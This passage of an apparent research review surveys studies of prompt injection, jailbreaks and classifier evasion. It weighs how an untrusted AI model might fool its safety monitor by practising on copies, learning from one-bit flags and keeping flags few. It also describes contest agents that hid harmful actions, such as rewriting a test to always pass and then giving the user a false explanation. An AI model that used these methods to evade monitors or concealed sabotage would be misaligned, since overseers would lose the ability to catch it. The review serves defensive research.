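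The rates also depended on the attacker's goal. GPT-5.5 gave the answer the attacker wanted in 81% of the tasks with that goal, but took harmful actions, such as changing files or sending messages, in 29% of the tasks where the attacker wanted those. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 41% and 8%.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested detection, which bears more directly on monitors. They gave fifteen models the original injections twice, once while the model was doing a task and once with a request to check the page for attacks. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, it flagged the same page when asked to check it. A model that follows an injection while working as an agent may therefore recognise it when working as a reviewer. Some of that 74% reflects models that also flag harmless pages, though. GPT-5.5 flagged about a fifth of them, and Claude Haiku 4.5 about two thirds.

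Kurakin and colleagues measured how much it helps an attacker to see the defender's reasoning. They used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the attacker, with 150 queries for each of 100 scenarios. When the defender was also Gemini 3.8 Flash, it held out in 73 scenarios with its reasoning hidden and in 61 with it visible. The more robust Gemini 4 Argon held out in all 100 with its reasoning hidden and in 92 with it visible. Against two older models, the difference was only two scenarios, which could easily be chance.

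Lessons from earlier scenarios helped the attacker more. Kurakin and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon attack Gemini 3.8 Flash, starting with no list of known strategies. The attacker failed in 35% of scenarios when the list stayed empty, but in only 5% when it could add its successful strategies to the list and use them in later scenarios. To benefit in this way, an untrusted model would need to be able to carry information from one task to the next and identify which of its attempts had worked.

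### Learning when almost every attempt fails

Reinforcement learning has trouble with strong defences because the attacker rarely earns a reward, a problem researchers call sparse rewards. In the usual method, the attacker writes a batch of texts and is trained to write more like those that scored above the batch's average. If the defence stops every text, they all score zero and the attacker learns nothing. If one text succeeds by luck, the attacker may start to produce slight variations on it and stop exploring.

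In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) gave their attacker, AutoInject, two sources of feedback. The first was testing. AutoInject could make up to 260 tests in each scenario, and each test showed whether the agent had taken the action the attacker wanted and whether the agent had finished the user's task. The second was a separate model that compared every new attack text with the best one so far and judged which was more likely to work. This gave the attacker feedback it could use to improve even when both texts had failed.

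The extra feedback helped most against the harder target. On banking tasks with GPT-5-nano as the agent, AutoInject succeeded 37% of the time. Its success rate fell to 25% without the comparisons, and to 17% when it also had no training and could only pick the best of many drafts. Against the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, every version succeeded at least 88% of the time. This fits the results on sequential tries, where learning added little if the first attempt already had a good chance of succeeding.

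AutoInject's comparisons came from a model on the attacker's side. So even if a developer hid a monitor's scores, an untrusted model could still get some guidance by judging its own drafts. It is unclear how good those judgements would be, since AutoInject also got a real result from the target after every test.

In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) changed the training method instead. Their version encourages variety when the attacker's texts become too similar, and gives extra weight to rare successes. They tested it on a small version of MetaSecAlign, one of the twelve defences. Their attacker succeeded on 87% of single attempts, compared with 5% for an attacker trained in the standard way. Given ten attempts, their attacker almost always succeeded at least once. It had trained on only 100 examples from one question-answering task, yet did well on twelve other sets of tasks.

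It was less successful against agents. On AgentDojo, the simulated office benchmark, it succeeded against GPT-5-nano on 24% of single attempts and in 38% of scenarios within ten attempts. Training on a wider range of agent tasks raised these figures to 52% and 75%.

The attacker that succeeded on 87% of single attempts had plenty of access to its target during training, when it tried many texts on the same defended model and learned whether each one worked. Counting only the queries made in the final test would leave out all of that practice, so the result doesn't show that a good attacker can do without access. The closest parallel for a monitor would be a company using the monitor's scores to train its coding model. That model could have had a lot of practice against the monitor before its first real attempt at sabotage, even if nobody ever showed it a score again.

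### Practice on a copy

An attacker without access to its target may still be able to practise on something similar. Wallace and colleagues tested this on an AI agent that Andon Labs built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and access to a close simulation, where it could send messages and see which tools the agent used in response.

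GPT-Red had to get the price of an expensive item cut to 50 cents, get the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It practised its attack in the simulation, then used it on the real agent and achieved all three goals.

This case falls between full feedback and none. GPT-Red got detailed feedback from the simulation, where its failures could not alert anyone running the real machine. But the attack had to work on a system GPT-Red had not practised on, so its success depended on how closely the simulation matched that system. OpenAI provided a good simulation, whereas an outsider would have had to build one. Because the test covered only one agent, it shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would work.

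Jain and colleagues tested how much an attack's success depends on the model it was developed against by replaying 62 series of inputs that had ended in a successful attack, both on the original model and on the other two. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the original model and 12% of trials on the others. Even an attack that succeeds on an exact copy of the target may therefore fail on the target, because a model does not always respond to the same text in the same way. Each trial replayed the whole series, including the attempts that had originally failed, so replaying a single input would probably have succeeded less often.

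The results also depended on which model the attacks were developed on. Attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks developed on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. AutoInject's results were also uneven. In one test on banking tasks, attacks developed on GPT-5-nano worked 45% of the time on GPT-4o-mini but less than 3% of the time on two Gemini models.

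To practise on a copy of a monitor, an untrusted model would need to identify the monitor's underlying model and instructions. Identifying the underlying model might be easy if it is widely available inside the company. The threshold for flagging work is harder to copy because it depends on how suspicious everyone else's work looks. The copy might therefore show which of two versions scores lower, but not whether either scores low enough to avoid being flagged.

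### GPT-5.6 and the lifespan of a weakness

GPT-Red's attacks were also often specific to one target. In an early run, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tested the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Many of the attacks did not transfer well.

A weakness can also disappear when the developer updates the model. OpenAI used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6, then had GPT-Red attack the finished model in the contest scenarios. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* puts GPT-Red's average success rate between 2.94% and 3.77% for the three versions of the model. Direct attacks, which come from the user instead of from material the agent reads, worked on the main version only about 0.05% of the time.

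The 4% is an average over attempts, so it isn't directly comparable to the 84% of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1. An attacker with enough attempts might still succeed in far more than 4% of the scenarios. But OpenAI ran the test without the other protections its deployed models have, so a real attacker would probably do worse.

GPT-5.6 did less well against GPT-Red's strongest attacks and on some whole types of task, all of which Wallace and colleagues had kept out of its training. Its resistance on these tests ranged from just over 50% to 89%, though some of the apparent failures were grading errors or ambiguous cases. But none of the old human attacks from the contest worked, so a developer who tested only with those would have concluded that the problem was solved.

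A success rate therefore describes one version of a model, and it can go out of date within months. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, a later model, is significantly more robust to injections than GPT-5.6. The rate can also change without retraining. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling the defender to trust the main task over later additions that contradicted the task. Across six scenarios, the attackers' success rate fell from 41% to 26%. In two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, the attackers went from 23 wins in 90 matches to none. In a scenario about protecting a password, the paragraph made no difference.

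A model that resists current attackers may also fail against later ones. GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks by GPT-Red, so its low failure rate against GPT-Red may partly reflect familiarity with that attacker. In experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon resisted three weaker Gemini models in all 100 scenarios. Against Gemini 4 Argon itself as the attacker, it held out in 87 scenarios after 150 queries, and in 66 when the attacker could use up to 320.

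A developer could in principle improve a monitor the way OpenAI improved GPT-5.6, by training it on examples from a strong attacker. OpenAI could produce its examples automatically because software and judging models could check whether an injection had worked. To train a code monitor, the developer would need realistic examples of sabotage and a reliable way to tell that each one did harm.

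## A public contest in which the attack also had to stay hidden

Most injection experiments count an attack as a success once the agent takes the harmful action, even if it then tells the user. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, the agent's reply also had to show no sign that anything was wrong. Contestants therefore had to hide the harmful action from a reader, as an untrusted model would have to.

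Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran the contest over three weeks with sponsorship from AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. They could choose from 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that use tools such as email, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a screen. The reported success rates cover 37 of these because the other four belonged to a pilot round.

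The harmful action was always related to the agent's job, so it stood out less than an unrelated action would have. In one coding scenario, text planted in a project's documentation led the agent to rewrite a test so that it always passed. The agent told the user that the change made the tests more stable. A coding model sabotaging a project might well make the same change and give the same explanation.

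### The two judges

Two automated judges decided whether an attack had succeeded. The first was a set of programmed checks for the harmful action, such as a particular tool call or file change. The second was a language model that scored the agent's response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of 7 on each. One criterion was always concealment, and another might be whether the agent gave the user a false explanation. Of the 41 scenarios, 32 used both judges, seven used only the programmed checks and two used only the language model.

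The scoring guide for one scenario shows how strict the concealment test was. An agent that questioned the planted instruction or asked for confirmation scored 3 at most. One that complied but hinted at where the idea came from scored between 4 and 6. To pass, the agent had to act confidently and raise no concerns.

Neither the programmed check nor the concealment test would have been enough alone. In a shopping scenario, the planted text was meant to make the agent buy three packs of coffee instead of one. The agent bought one pack, as the user had asked, and its reply passed the concealment test because there was no unrequested purchase to conceal. The programmed check correctly marked the attack as a failure.

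Of the 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate per attempt and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest. For some models, Dziemian and colleagues also give the share of harmful actions that passed the language-model judge:

| Model | Harmful action taken | Share of those that also passed the second judge | Full success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3% | 42% | 1.3% |
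| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 3% | 37% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2% | 24% | 0.5% |

(For the Claude models, the first column is the last column divided by the middle one.)

The middle column is the most useful for thinking about monitors because it covers only cases where the agent has already done harm. Opus rarely took the harmful action, and when it did, its response failed the second judge about three-quarters of the time. When Gemini took the harmful action, its response failed about half the time.

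Even these shares probably make hiding look easier than it was. The judges scored only submitted attacks, and contestants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit. They had little reason to submit an attack if the agent had warned the user about it.

### How the second judge differed from a monitor

The second judge did part of a monitor's job. It read the agent's last turn, including the tool calls, but did not consider the agent's private reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues removed the planted text from the judge's input, so the text could not fool the judge directly.

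But the judge was given a description of the attack and asked how well the agent had covered it up, not whether the agent's actions looked harmful. A pass from this judge therefore doesn't mean that a monitor would have missed the attack. A response could pass even with the harmful tool call in plain view, and a monitor reading the same record might have flagged that call.

The judge also had an advantage over a monitor because it was told what harm to look for, and nobody describes the harm to a monitor in advance. It also had no honest work to sort through and could fail any number of responses. Dziemian and colleagues chose the pass mark of 7 from experience with earlier contests and did not tune it to the new data.

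The agents were also poor at hiding things because the planted text had to make them both act and keep quiet about it. An untrusted model would not have this difficulty, since it would write both the harmful change and the explanation, and would know what to leave out. That Opus usually revealed what it had done when tricked is therefore weak evidence that it would do so if it were pursuing its own aims.

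After each submission, contestants saw their score on each criterion and could revise the attack and resubmit. An untrusted model could reread and discard its own drafts, but it would not usually see a monitor's scores.

### A steady rate of success

Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that, for every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign of a plateau.

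Contestants could keep up a steady rate of success without finding new weaknesses, because Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates and counted a successful attack with a few words changed as a new success. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that between them worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. For three models, successes came faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because someone found an effective strategy and people then reused it.

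Total successes can also keep rising while attacks on some scenarios never succeed, as was true of most scenarios with Opus. An untrusted model attempting one particular act of sabotage would be in a similar position to a contestant attacking one particular scenario, because the steady overall rate would not show whether more tries would ever work.

The success rates are also hard to compare between models because contestants chose where to spend their effort. The 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of the activity, so the results depend heavily on what a few skilled attackers chose to do. The scenarios also differed in difficulty. Attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against tool-using agents, 3.1% against agents that operate a screen and 2.5% against coding agents. Attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 16.2% of the time in the screen scenarios, which raised its average considerably.

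Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and made the default choice of model effectively random. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. They found no clear link between a model's success rate and its number of attackers, and concluded that the ranking reflects the models themselves. That seems right for large gaps, such as the one between Opus and Gemini. It is less convincing for small gaps, because models with similar numbers of attackers may still have faced attackers of different skill or a different mix of scenarios.

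This contest will also be hard to compare with later ones because different people will take part. Gray Swan launched a follow-up in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. The company's chief executive said that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A lower success rate could therefore mean that the models have improved, or that fewer good attackers took part.

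### Replaying successful attacks on other models

Running the same attacks on every model gives a fairer comparison and shows how well attacks transfer. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine from each pairing of a model and a scenario, on all 13 models and two others. They left out the screen scenarios for models that could not read images.

The replayed attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Opus and 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba. The models ranked mostly as they had in the contest. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the easiest target by a wide margin. The replayed attacks worked on it 45% of the time, slightly less often than on Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier.

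Each model's rate includes attacks that had already worked on that model, which noticeably raises the rate for Opus. Only 44 of the attacks came from successes against Opus, but at least half of them worked on it again, and they account for about a third or more of its failures in the replay. Attacks developed on other models worked on Opus at most about 1.7% of the time.

How well an attack transferred to other models depended heavily on which model it had originally beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, and those that had beaten Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked 12% to 69% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models, but 1% of the time on Sonnet and 0% on Opus. Gray Swan was confident enough in this pattern to publish 95 attacks on Qwen3 VL that had failed on every closed model.

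*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on an earlier Gray Swan contest with 22 models and no concealment rule. It describes the same pattern, in which attacks that beat the more robust models transferred best. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou says 15% to 50% of the attacks from that contest worked across different models.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more basic weakness to beat a robust model, and that other models share this weakness. Simpler tricks work on vulnerable models but fail on stronger ones. CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, likewise suggests in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that the most general attacks exploit shared weaknesses in how models follow instructions.

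Contestants broke Opus in only about a third of the scenarios, and another possible explanation is that these were the easiest ones. If so, almost any attack that succeeded in them might also do well on other models. The range of 44% to 81% therefore doesn't show how much of the success came from strong attacks and how much from easy scenarios.

The range is also imprecise. With 44 attacks, a measured rate of 44% has a margin of error of about ±15 percentage points, and more if several of the attacks are alike. Contestants could also adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on others, so some of the attacks may have been developed against more than one model. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the transfer rates.

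An attacker who can practise only on a substitute for the real target learns very little by fooling one that is easier to fool than the target. Success on a harder substitute than the target is much more informative, though it takes many more attempts. Still, even the attacks that had succeeded against Opus failed between 19% and 56% of the time on other models, and a single failure might be enough to expose an untrusted model.

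A less capable monitor is not necessarily easier to fool. An untrusted model is usually more capable than its monitor and could practise on itself, but the pattern concerns robustness, not capability, so the model may not have the easier direction. Across the 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between attack success rates and scores on a test of scientific knowledge, and it could easily have been chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on that test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

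### Attacks developed on a small open model

Contestants wrote their attacks in ordinary language. In June 2026, Hofer and colleagues tested whether a different kind of attack transfers between models. They used a gradient method to search for short strings of text to place before and after an instruction, and most of the strings it found were gibberish. They ran the search on the small open model Qwen3-4B. They then took the strings that had worked at least some of the time on that model and tried them unchanged on seven other models, using 20 AgentDojo scenarios.

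Some strings were tailored to a single scenario, and others were meant to work across many:

| Model | Success, tailored strings | Success, general strings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B (used in the search) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% each | under 2% each |

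The strings kept a good part of their effect on a Qwen model almost 60 times larger, but lost nearly all of it on models from other companies. For this kind of attack, a small model would be a useful substitute for the target only if both came from the same family.

Hofer and colleagues conclude that needing access to the target is still a real barrier for attackers. When they ran their black-box search directly on GPT-5, about 5% of attempts succeeded, and the better version of the search broke 30% of scenarios at least once in four independent runs. Strings transferred from open models worked on GPT-5 less than 1% of the time. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the search on GPT-5 produced readable text and the transferred strings were mostly gibberish. Readable attacks developed on Qwen3-4B might have transferred better.

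There is some reason to doubt they would have done much better. Blunt commands that claimed special authority often worked against Qwen3-4B on the first attempt. GPT-5 tended to ignore such commands, and the attacks that succeeded against it looked like a normal part of the document or task. A search on Qwen3-4B would usually stop before finding anything so subtle, because something cruder would already have worked. This fits the contest's finding that attacks on vulnerable models rarely transfer to robust ones.

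An attack's success can depend on the type of task as well as the model. Hofer and colleagues developed some general attacks on office, banking and chat tasks, then tried them on travel bookings. The attacks worked almost as well as before on Qwen3-4B, but their success rate fell to zero on GPT-5. Practicing on the right model may therefore help little if the real task is different. AutoInject, the attacker trained by Chen and colleagues, had a related problem. When its attacks were moved to other models with the same goal and type of task, the agents still did the user's work about as well as usual, but they did it less well when the attacks also had to cover other tasks and goals, which might lead someone to look more closely.

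Other kinds of attack do transfer between model families. *JailBound* (2026) developed jailbreaks on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and they worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 21% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the strings of Hofer and colleagues. In *ECHO* (2026), jailbreaks developed on a Gemma model had a 79% success rate on a small Qwen model, with 25 prompts to try per goal, compared with 66% to 67% for jailbreaks moved between two Llama 2 models. But unlike the injections in AgentDojo, a jailbreak does not have to make the model carry out a precise action.

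*SEAL* (2026) is a closer comparison because it attacks agents through their tools. One of its two types of attack, developed on small open models, remained effective on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. The attacks also transferred better from Qwen to Llama than from Llama to Qwen. Because the Llama models were generally easier to attack, the researchers suggest that attacks developed on a more resistant substitute model are more general, as the contest results also imply. The attacks that Hofer and colleagues tested may therefore have failed to transfer across model families because they were gibberish strings, or because they were developed on a single small model. Hofer and colleagues note that searching over several models at once might produce attacks that transfer better.

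*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found that models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses. This matters for monitoring because an untrusted model may be closely related to its monitor. If the untrusted model submitted whichever of its drafts it rated least suspicious, a monitor with the same blind spots would be more likely to pass that draft.

A developer could respond by using a monitor from another company. Hofer and colleagues' results offer some support for this, but *SEAL* and *ECHO* show that switching model families does not reliably stop an attack. All of these experiments measured whether planted text or a jailbreak could steer a second model, not whether two models would overlook the same sabotaged code. A developer could test that directly by giving both models the same examples and comparing the ones they miss.

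## Classifiers that answer only flagged or not flagged

An attacker with no good substitute for the target has to practise on the target itself and may learn very little from each try. Many classifiers only block a text or let it through, without revealing the confidence score that the search attack on the twelve defences received. An untrusted model might learn just as little about its monitor, perhaps only whether the company accepted its work.

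Nearly every attempt fails, so a bare flag normally doesn't show an attacker how to improve. Pass-or-fail scores were of little use to the search attack for the same reason.

In information theory, a yes-or-no answer carries a full bit of information only when both answers are equally likely. If a classifier flags 999 of every 1,000 attempts, each answer carries about 0.011 bits on average, so the attacker needs nearly 90 tests to learn as much as from one test with even odds.

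### How the number of queries depends on feedback

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, measured how the number of queries an attacker needs depends on how much information each query reveals. They ran jailbreaks and two other kinds of attack on seven language models, with a limit of 2,000 queries. Attackers who saw only the model's written answer needed about a thousand queries. Those who also saw the probabilities the model gave to each token needed about a hundred, and those who saw the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen.

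When the attacker used the classifier's answers to revise its texts, doubling the information per query roughly halved the number of queries it needed. An attacker that only paraphrased its texts, without using the answers, needed far more queries, and extra information per query did not bring the same reduction.

Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a minimum number of queries, log₂(1/ε) / *I*, for an attacker that accepts a probability ε of failing, where *I* is the number of bits each query reveals about success. The formula treats an attack as learning a hidden fact, which is not quite the same as finding a text that works, so it is more useful for judging how the number of queries changes with feedback than for predicting the number itself.

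In these experiments, the attacker always saw at least a full written answer. An attacker that learns only whether an attempt was flagged should need more queries, and probably far more against a strong classifier.

### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

Anthropic protects some of its models with Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for dangerous material such as help with biological weapons. In a public challenge with prizes of up to $15,000, people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get past one version, in more than 300,000 chats. Four of them extracted harmful answers to the eight target questions, and only one found a fully universal jailbreak, a single attack that works across many questions.

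In February 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026), which describes an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks using one bit of feedback per query, whether the classifier flagged it or not. They tested the attack on the Constitutional Classifiers that protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on the classifier that screened requests to GPT-5. The attack looks for text to put in front of a forbidden question so that the classifier doesn't flag it.

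| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Queries used | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Money spent | $330 | $210 |
| Average score without the attack | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the attack | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Best score in 50 queries per question | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The scores measure how much of the required technical detail the model gave on biology questions that the researchers had not used to develop the attack. With basic extra prompting, the average for Sonnet 4.5 rose to 68%. The averages exclude empty replies, including those where the classifier blocked the exchange, so they don't measure how often the attack got past the classifier. The two columns come from different sets of questions.

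Anthropic has since measured evasion directly. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the attack on the deployed Constitutional Classifiers, then tried the resulting texts with 25 harmful biology requests on three Claude models. Between 92% and 100% of the requests got through, depending on the model.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the models on five sets of science questions and found that the attack reduced the three models' usual accuracy by less than 5%. Complex ciphers, which hide a request in code, evaded the classifier 52% to 92% of the time but reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. Disguise had a similar drawback for the paraphrased injections in *Confidently Wrong*. Boundary Point Jailbreaking largely avoids that trade-off, and the texts that fooled the classifier most thoroughly reduced accuracy no more than the others.

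Although the attack was cheap to run, Davies and colleagues spent months developing it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the work, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. The attack dealt only with the classifiers, so Davies and colleagues used a simple existing jailbreak to overcome the models' own refusals.

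These classifiers are much closer to a real monitor than the small filters among the twelve defences. They are strong and in commercial use, and thousands of hours of human testing had found little wrong with them. A monitor's success against human testers is therefore weaker evidence of its strength than it may seem.

The classifier's task was different from a monitor's, though, because it only had to recognise the subject of a forbidden question that was in plain view. A monitor has to find harm that the untrusted model has disguised as ordinary work. The added text in the published example also looks like random words and symbols. A coding model that put similar text in its code might get past a classifier, but a simple check for gibberish could catch it.

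### Classifiers that vary their answers

Davies and colleagues assume that the classifier is deterministic, meaning it always gives the same answer to the same text. They did not study classifiers whose answers vary a lot.

The assumption that the classifier is deterministic matters because an attacker has to compare texts. A deterministic classifier changes its answer only when the text changes, but if the classifier's answers vary, a different answer may be due to chance. Suppose a classifier flags one text 50% of the time and another 45% of the time. An attacker would need to test each text about 1,500 times to tell reliably which one is flagged less often.

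A monitor built on a large language model may well give the same code change different scores on different runs. Its threshold may also move as other outputs become more or less suspicious. Both would make one-bit feedback less useful to an untrusted model.

A developer could add variation on purpose by choosing at random between two similarly trained classifiers. After reproducing the attack, Anthropic found in a preliminary analysis that this may improve robustness, even if the attack can beat each classifier alone. The analysis also suggested that classifiers that read a model's internal states may resist the attack better than those that read text, and that training a classifier on successful attack texts may help it detect new ones. Davies and colleagues expect measures like these to slow the attack down but doubt that any defence that judges one interaction at a time can fully prevent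 it.

### Why a flagged query costs more

Boundary Point Jailbreaking triggers many flags while it searches. Davies and colleagues don't report how many, but even if the classifier flagged only 1% of the 660,000 queries, that would be 6,600 flags. If the company closed an account after ten flags, the attacker would need 660 accounts.

The researchers' accounts were exempt from such bans. The researchers acknowledge that repeated flags would probably have gotten ordinary accounts banned. The $330 therefore covers the queries but not the expense of dealing with bans, which could be a real attacker's largest.

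Researchers who attacked image classifiers had faced the same problem. The first attack to use only the classifier's decisions needed more than 100,000 queries to make small, reliable changes to an image. Later attacks needed 10 to 1,000 times fewer queries, and researchers ranked them by total queries.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that this was the wrong measure for attacks on security systems. Their main example is someone trying to get a banned image past a social network's filter. Uploading a harmless photo costs almost nothing, but an image that the filter flags can lead the company to slow down, suspend or close the account. They propose counting the two costs separately:

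total cost = (all queries × basic cost per query) + (flagged queries × extra cost per flag)

They estimated the difference from Facebook's published rules, which let users upload 1,000 photos to an album but stopped them from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. On this basis, they estimated that a flagged query is 1,000 to 10,000 times as damaging to an attacker as an unflagged one. Yet in the six attacks they measured, the classifier flagged 50% to 84% of queries.

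### The egg-dropping problem

In many image attacks, the attacker repeatedly looks for the point where a classifier changes its answer. For example, a harmless picture might be gradually turned into a banned one over 100 versions. The classifier allows the early versions and flags the later ones, and the attacker wants to find the first one it flags.

Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor of a building from which an egg can fall without breaking. Each test is a dropped egg, and each flag is a broken one. There are three ways to search 100 steps:

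| Method | Queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---:|---:|
| Halve the remaining range each time | about 7 | about half |
| Go up in tens until a flag, then in ones through the last ten | up to about 20 | 2 |
| Go up one step at a time | up to 100 | 1 |

Halving is the fastest method, but about half of its tests are flagged. Going up one step at a time is slow, but only the last test is flagged.

The best method depends on the penalty for a flag. Suppose each query counts as one unit and each flag adds a penalty. With the figures in the table, halving gives the lowest total if the penalty is below about 9 units, going up in tens gives the lowest from there to 80, and going up one step at a time gives the lowest above that.

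All three methods find the same step, which gives the attacker about 6.6 bits of information. Halving yields about two bits per flag. The slowest method yields all 6.6 bits while raising only one flag, because unflagged answers are informative too. A low number of flags therefore doesn't prove that nobody is testing the system.

### Fewer flags, many more queries

Debenedetti and colleagues rebuilt several image attacks along these lines and cut the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. The increase in other queries ranged from modest to enormous. These are approximate figures for three attacks on a standard image classifier:

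| Attack | Flagged queries, before and after | Unflagged queries, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|
| RayS | 244 → 103 | 84 → 290 |
| OPT | 4,975 → 686 | 4,756 → 1.7 million |
| HopSkipJump | 953 → 611 | 799 → 1.1 million |

(RayS limits the change to any single pixel, while the figures for the other two use a limit on the overall change, so the RayS row is not directly comparable with the others.)

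The largest reduction in flags was 7.3-fold, for OPT, an old and inefficient attack. The rebuilt version drew only about 1.4 times fewer flags than the original HopSkipJump and needed around a thousand times as many queries in total. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that such attacks make sense only if a flag harms the attacker about a thousand times as much as an ordinary query.

The trade-off was better for RayS, where the rebuilt attack more than halved the number of flagged queries and raised the total number of queries by only about a fifth. A version with a two-stage search reduced both flagged and unflagged queries, so some of the original attack's flagged queries had not helped the attacker.

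Debenedetti and colleagues also tried RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images. The detector flagged 172 of the original attack's 225 queries, while the rebuilt attack needed 311 queries but had only 79 flagged. At seven violations per account, the attacker would need 12 accounts instead of 25. Even so, 79 flags is a lot for an attacker who can't keep opening new accounts.

Unflagged queries also use up an attacker's resources. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) point out that one of the rebuilt attacks makes about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. On X, which allowed 2,400 posts a day, they estimate that an attacker might lose 10 accounts to 100 flags but would use up about 400 making a million harmless posts.

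They therefore designed a method that works for any ratio between the two costs. In the 100-step example, if a flagged query costs nine times as much as an unflagged one, the first test is a tenth of the way along instead of halfway. If that query isn't flagged, the next test is a tenth of the way through what remains. When the two costs are equal, the method is ordinary halving, and when a flagged query costs vastly more, it goes up one step at a time. They similarly adjusted the part of the attack that determines how to change the image.

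In some settings, the new method's changes to images were up to about 40% smaller for the same total number of queries, with flagged queries weighted more heavily. The gains were slight when a flagged query counted two to five times as much as an ordinary one, and large when it counted 100 or 1,000 times as much.

Attackers find it harder to limit the number of flagged queries when the target system reads text rather than images. An image attack can blend two pictures in tiny steps, but text changes in whole words or characters. Salmani and colleagues say this makes their method difficult to adapt to language models. Sabotaged code also has no obvious scale from harmless to harmful, and a change halfway to working sabotage may do nothing.

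### Looking across many queries

Davies and colleagues recommend that defenders add batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many queries. They also recommend several layers of defence, with some analysis in real time and some afterwards, so that one missed interaction doesn't defeat the whole system. Anthropic and OpenAI have developed measures against the attack.

In November 2026, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues tested a defence of this kind in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*. The defence ran an ordinary classifier on each query and grouped the query with similar ones from any user. Once a group contained five different queries, a second model read a sample of them and decided whether they looked like an attack. If they did, the defence blocked every later query in that group.

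Boundary Point Jailbreaking succeeded on 77% of 35 harmful requests against the ordinary classifier alone, and on none with the grouping added. The grouping also cut the success rate of PAIR, another automated attack, from 80% to 9%. Both attacks send many similar queries, so the defence soon blocked the groups containing them. After that, every query in those groups got the same answer, and the attacker could learn nothing more from them.

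The grouping also blocked harmless queries, because ordinary users often ask similar things. The false positive rate rose from 0.35% to 3.5%. In the billing example, where reviewers could read 1% of outputs, a monitor with a 3.5% rate would flag more than three times as much honest work as they could read. Sabolić and colleagues suggest that better instructions for the second model might lower the rate, but they did not test this.

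They then adapted the attacks to the defence, and the success rate rose to between 97% and 100%. The adapted attacks still worked well when the attacker only partly knew how the defence grouped queries. Another attack aimed to make the defence too disruptive to keep, and raised the share of harmless queries it blocked by about five percentage points. For image classifiers, researchers proposed tracking similar queries in 2019 and extended the idea to all users at once in 2022, but an adaptive attack broke those defences too in 2023.

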